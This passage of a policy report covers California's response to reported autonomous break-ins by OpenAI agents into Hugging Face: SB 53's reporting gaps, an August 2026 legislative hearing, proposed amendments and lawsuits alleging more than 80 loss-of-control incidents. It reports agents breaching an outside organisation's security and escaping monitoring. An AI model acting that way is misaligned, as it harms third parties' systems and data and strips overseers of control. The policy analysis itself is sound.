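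OpenAI could also have broken SB 53 by failing to provide monitoring or isolation that its published framework promised, whether or not the break-in itself was reportable.

### The August 2026 hearing

The 10 August hearing, titled *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity*, was a joint session of the Assembly's privacy committee and its select committee on cybersecurity (California Assembly, 2026). Legislators had scheduled it before the break-ins became public.

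Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee and presided over its approval of SB 53, was the law's sharpest critic. She said it was "not a secret" that no company met the law's thresholds when it passed, and that it was unclear whether anyone was complying. She also said the law left "gaping holes", because a very serious cyberattack might still cost less than $1 billion. Her criticism slightly overstates the gap for loss of control, which is reportable if it causes even one death or injury, but it holds for attacks that damage only property or data.

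Bauer-Kahan asked Snow whether companies had sent any reports through the state's new portal. Snow did not give a number but said his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on the incidents. He acknowledged that the state had learned of them through voluntary disclosure. He was still evaluating the thresholds and offered to work with the Legislature if they needed to change. Bauer-Kahan thought OpenAI's promised account of the incident would probably help the state more than anything SB 53 required.

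The companies' witnesses did not defend the thresholds. Guru suggested that the computing threshold might need to come down because less capable models were also doing dangerous things. SB 53 encourages developers to report incidents with smaller models but does not require it. Lindsay, who noted that he was not a policy expert, declined to classify the Hugging Face incident under the law while OpenAI was still investigating. He told the committees that OpenAI supported rules requiring safety frameworks, testing before release and reports of serious incidents.

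Anthropic's witness also proposed that the state support tests on simulated versions of California's most important networks. Such tests would address the weakest part of the hacking evidence, which is how well an attack would work against systems people depend on. A good simulation would need to copy the state's weaknesses, including those of its poorly protected water districts, so officials would have to keep its details secret.

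### Amendments and lawsuits

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to frontier models that are still in training or evaluation. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that developers would have to monitor these models for serious incidents. OpenAI's definition covers behavior that "could" get past an outside organisation's security and expose its confidential data. The Hugging Face break-in would have met that definition, and Anthropic's three cases probably would have too. The word "could" means that behavior would count even before it caused damage. But the definition would not cover an agent that harmed only its developer's own systems, even if it had escaped all monitoring.

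Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. He is probably right about reporting. The vetoed bill would have given developers 72 hours to report an event that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, even if no one had yet been harmed. The risk could have increased, for example, through a critical failure of the developer's controls or a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested. OpenAI could still have disputed whether the risk had increased.

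It is harder to say whether SB 1047 would have prevented the break-in. Nathan Calvin, now general counsel at Encode, argued that mandatory audits and a duty to take precautions could have helped. An auditor might have asked about the irregular activity that OpenAI detected in May, two months before the break-in became public. The METR and Redwood investigators could not pursue that question properly because OpenAI limited their review to 18 days in June and July, and they agreed not to examine how well the company had responded. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, who had both asked Newsom to veto the bill, told Mission Local that they did not regret it, though Khanna still wanted federal regulation.

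By late October, legislators were calling for a "comprehensive" set of AI safeguards after questioning company executives and experts at another hearing (Leathley, 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*). In November, Singer and colleagues also advised the state to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Newsom's office published its own recommendations for stronger rules the same month.

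The lawsuits relied on other laws. On 29 September the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer crime statute. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the suit also cites a state law, in force since January, that stops a defendant from arguing that its AI "autonomously caused the harm". OpenAI called the case "completely without merit".

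Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the Attorney General's Office accuses it of knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and of misleading the public. Bonta called the Hugging Face incident "entirely foreseeable", according to *'Autonomous' Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (2026). The suit's main claims are unfair competition and public nuisance. Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations, and to impose penalties of $2,500 per violation for each of two defendants.

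The complaint also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 to the public. If that is correct, estimates of how often such incidents occur based on OpenAI's public disclosures would have been too low by a factor of about three. If a court counted each of the 80 once against both defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, less than half the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. Courts may count differently, and the court order would probably matter more to OpenAI than the money.
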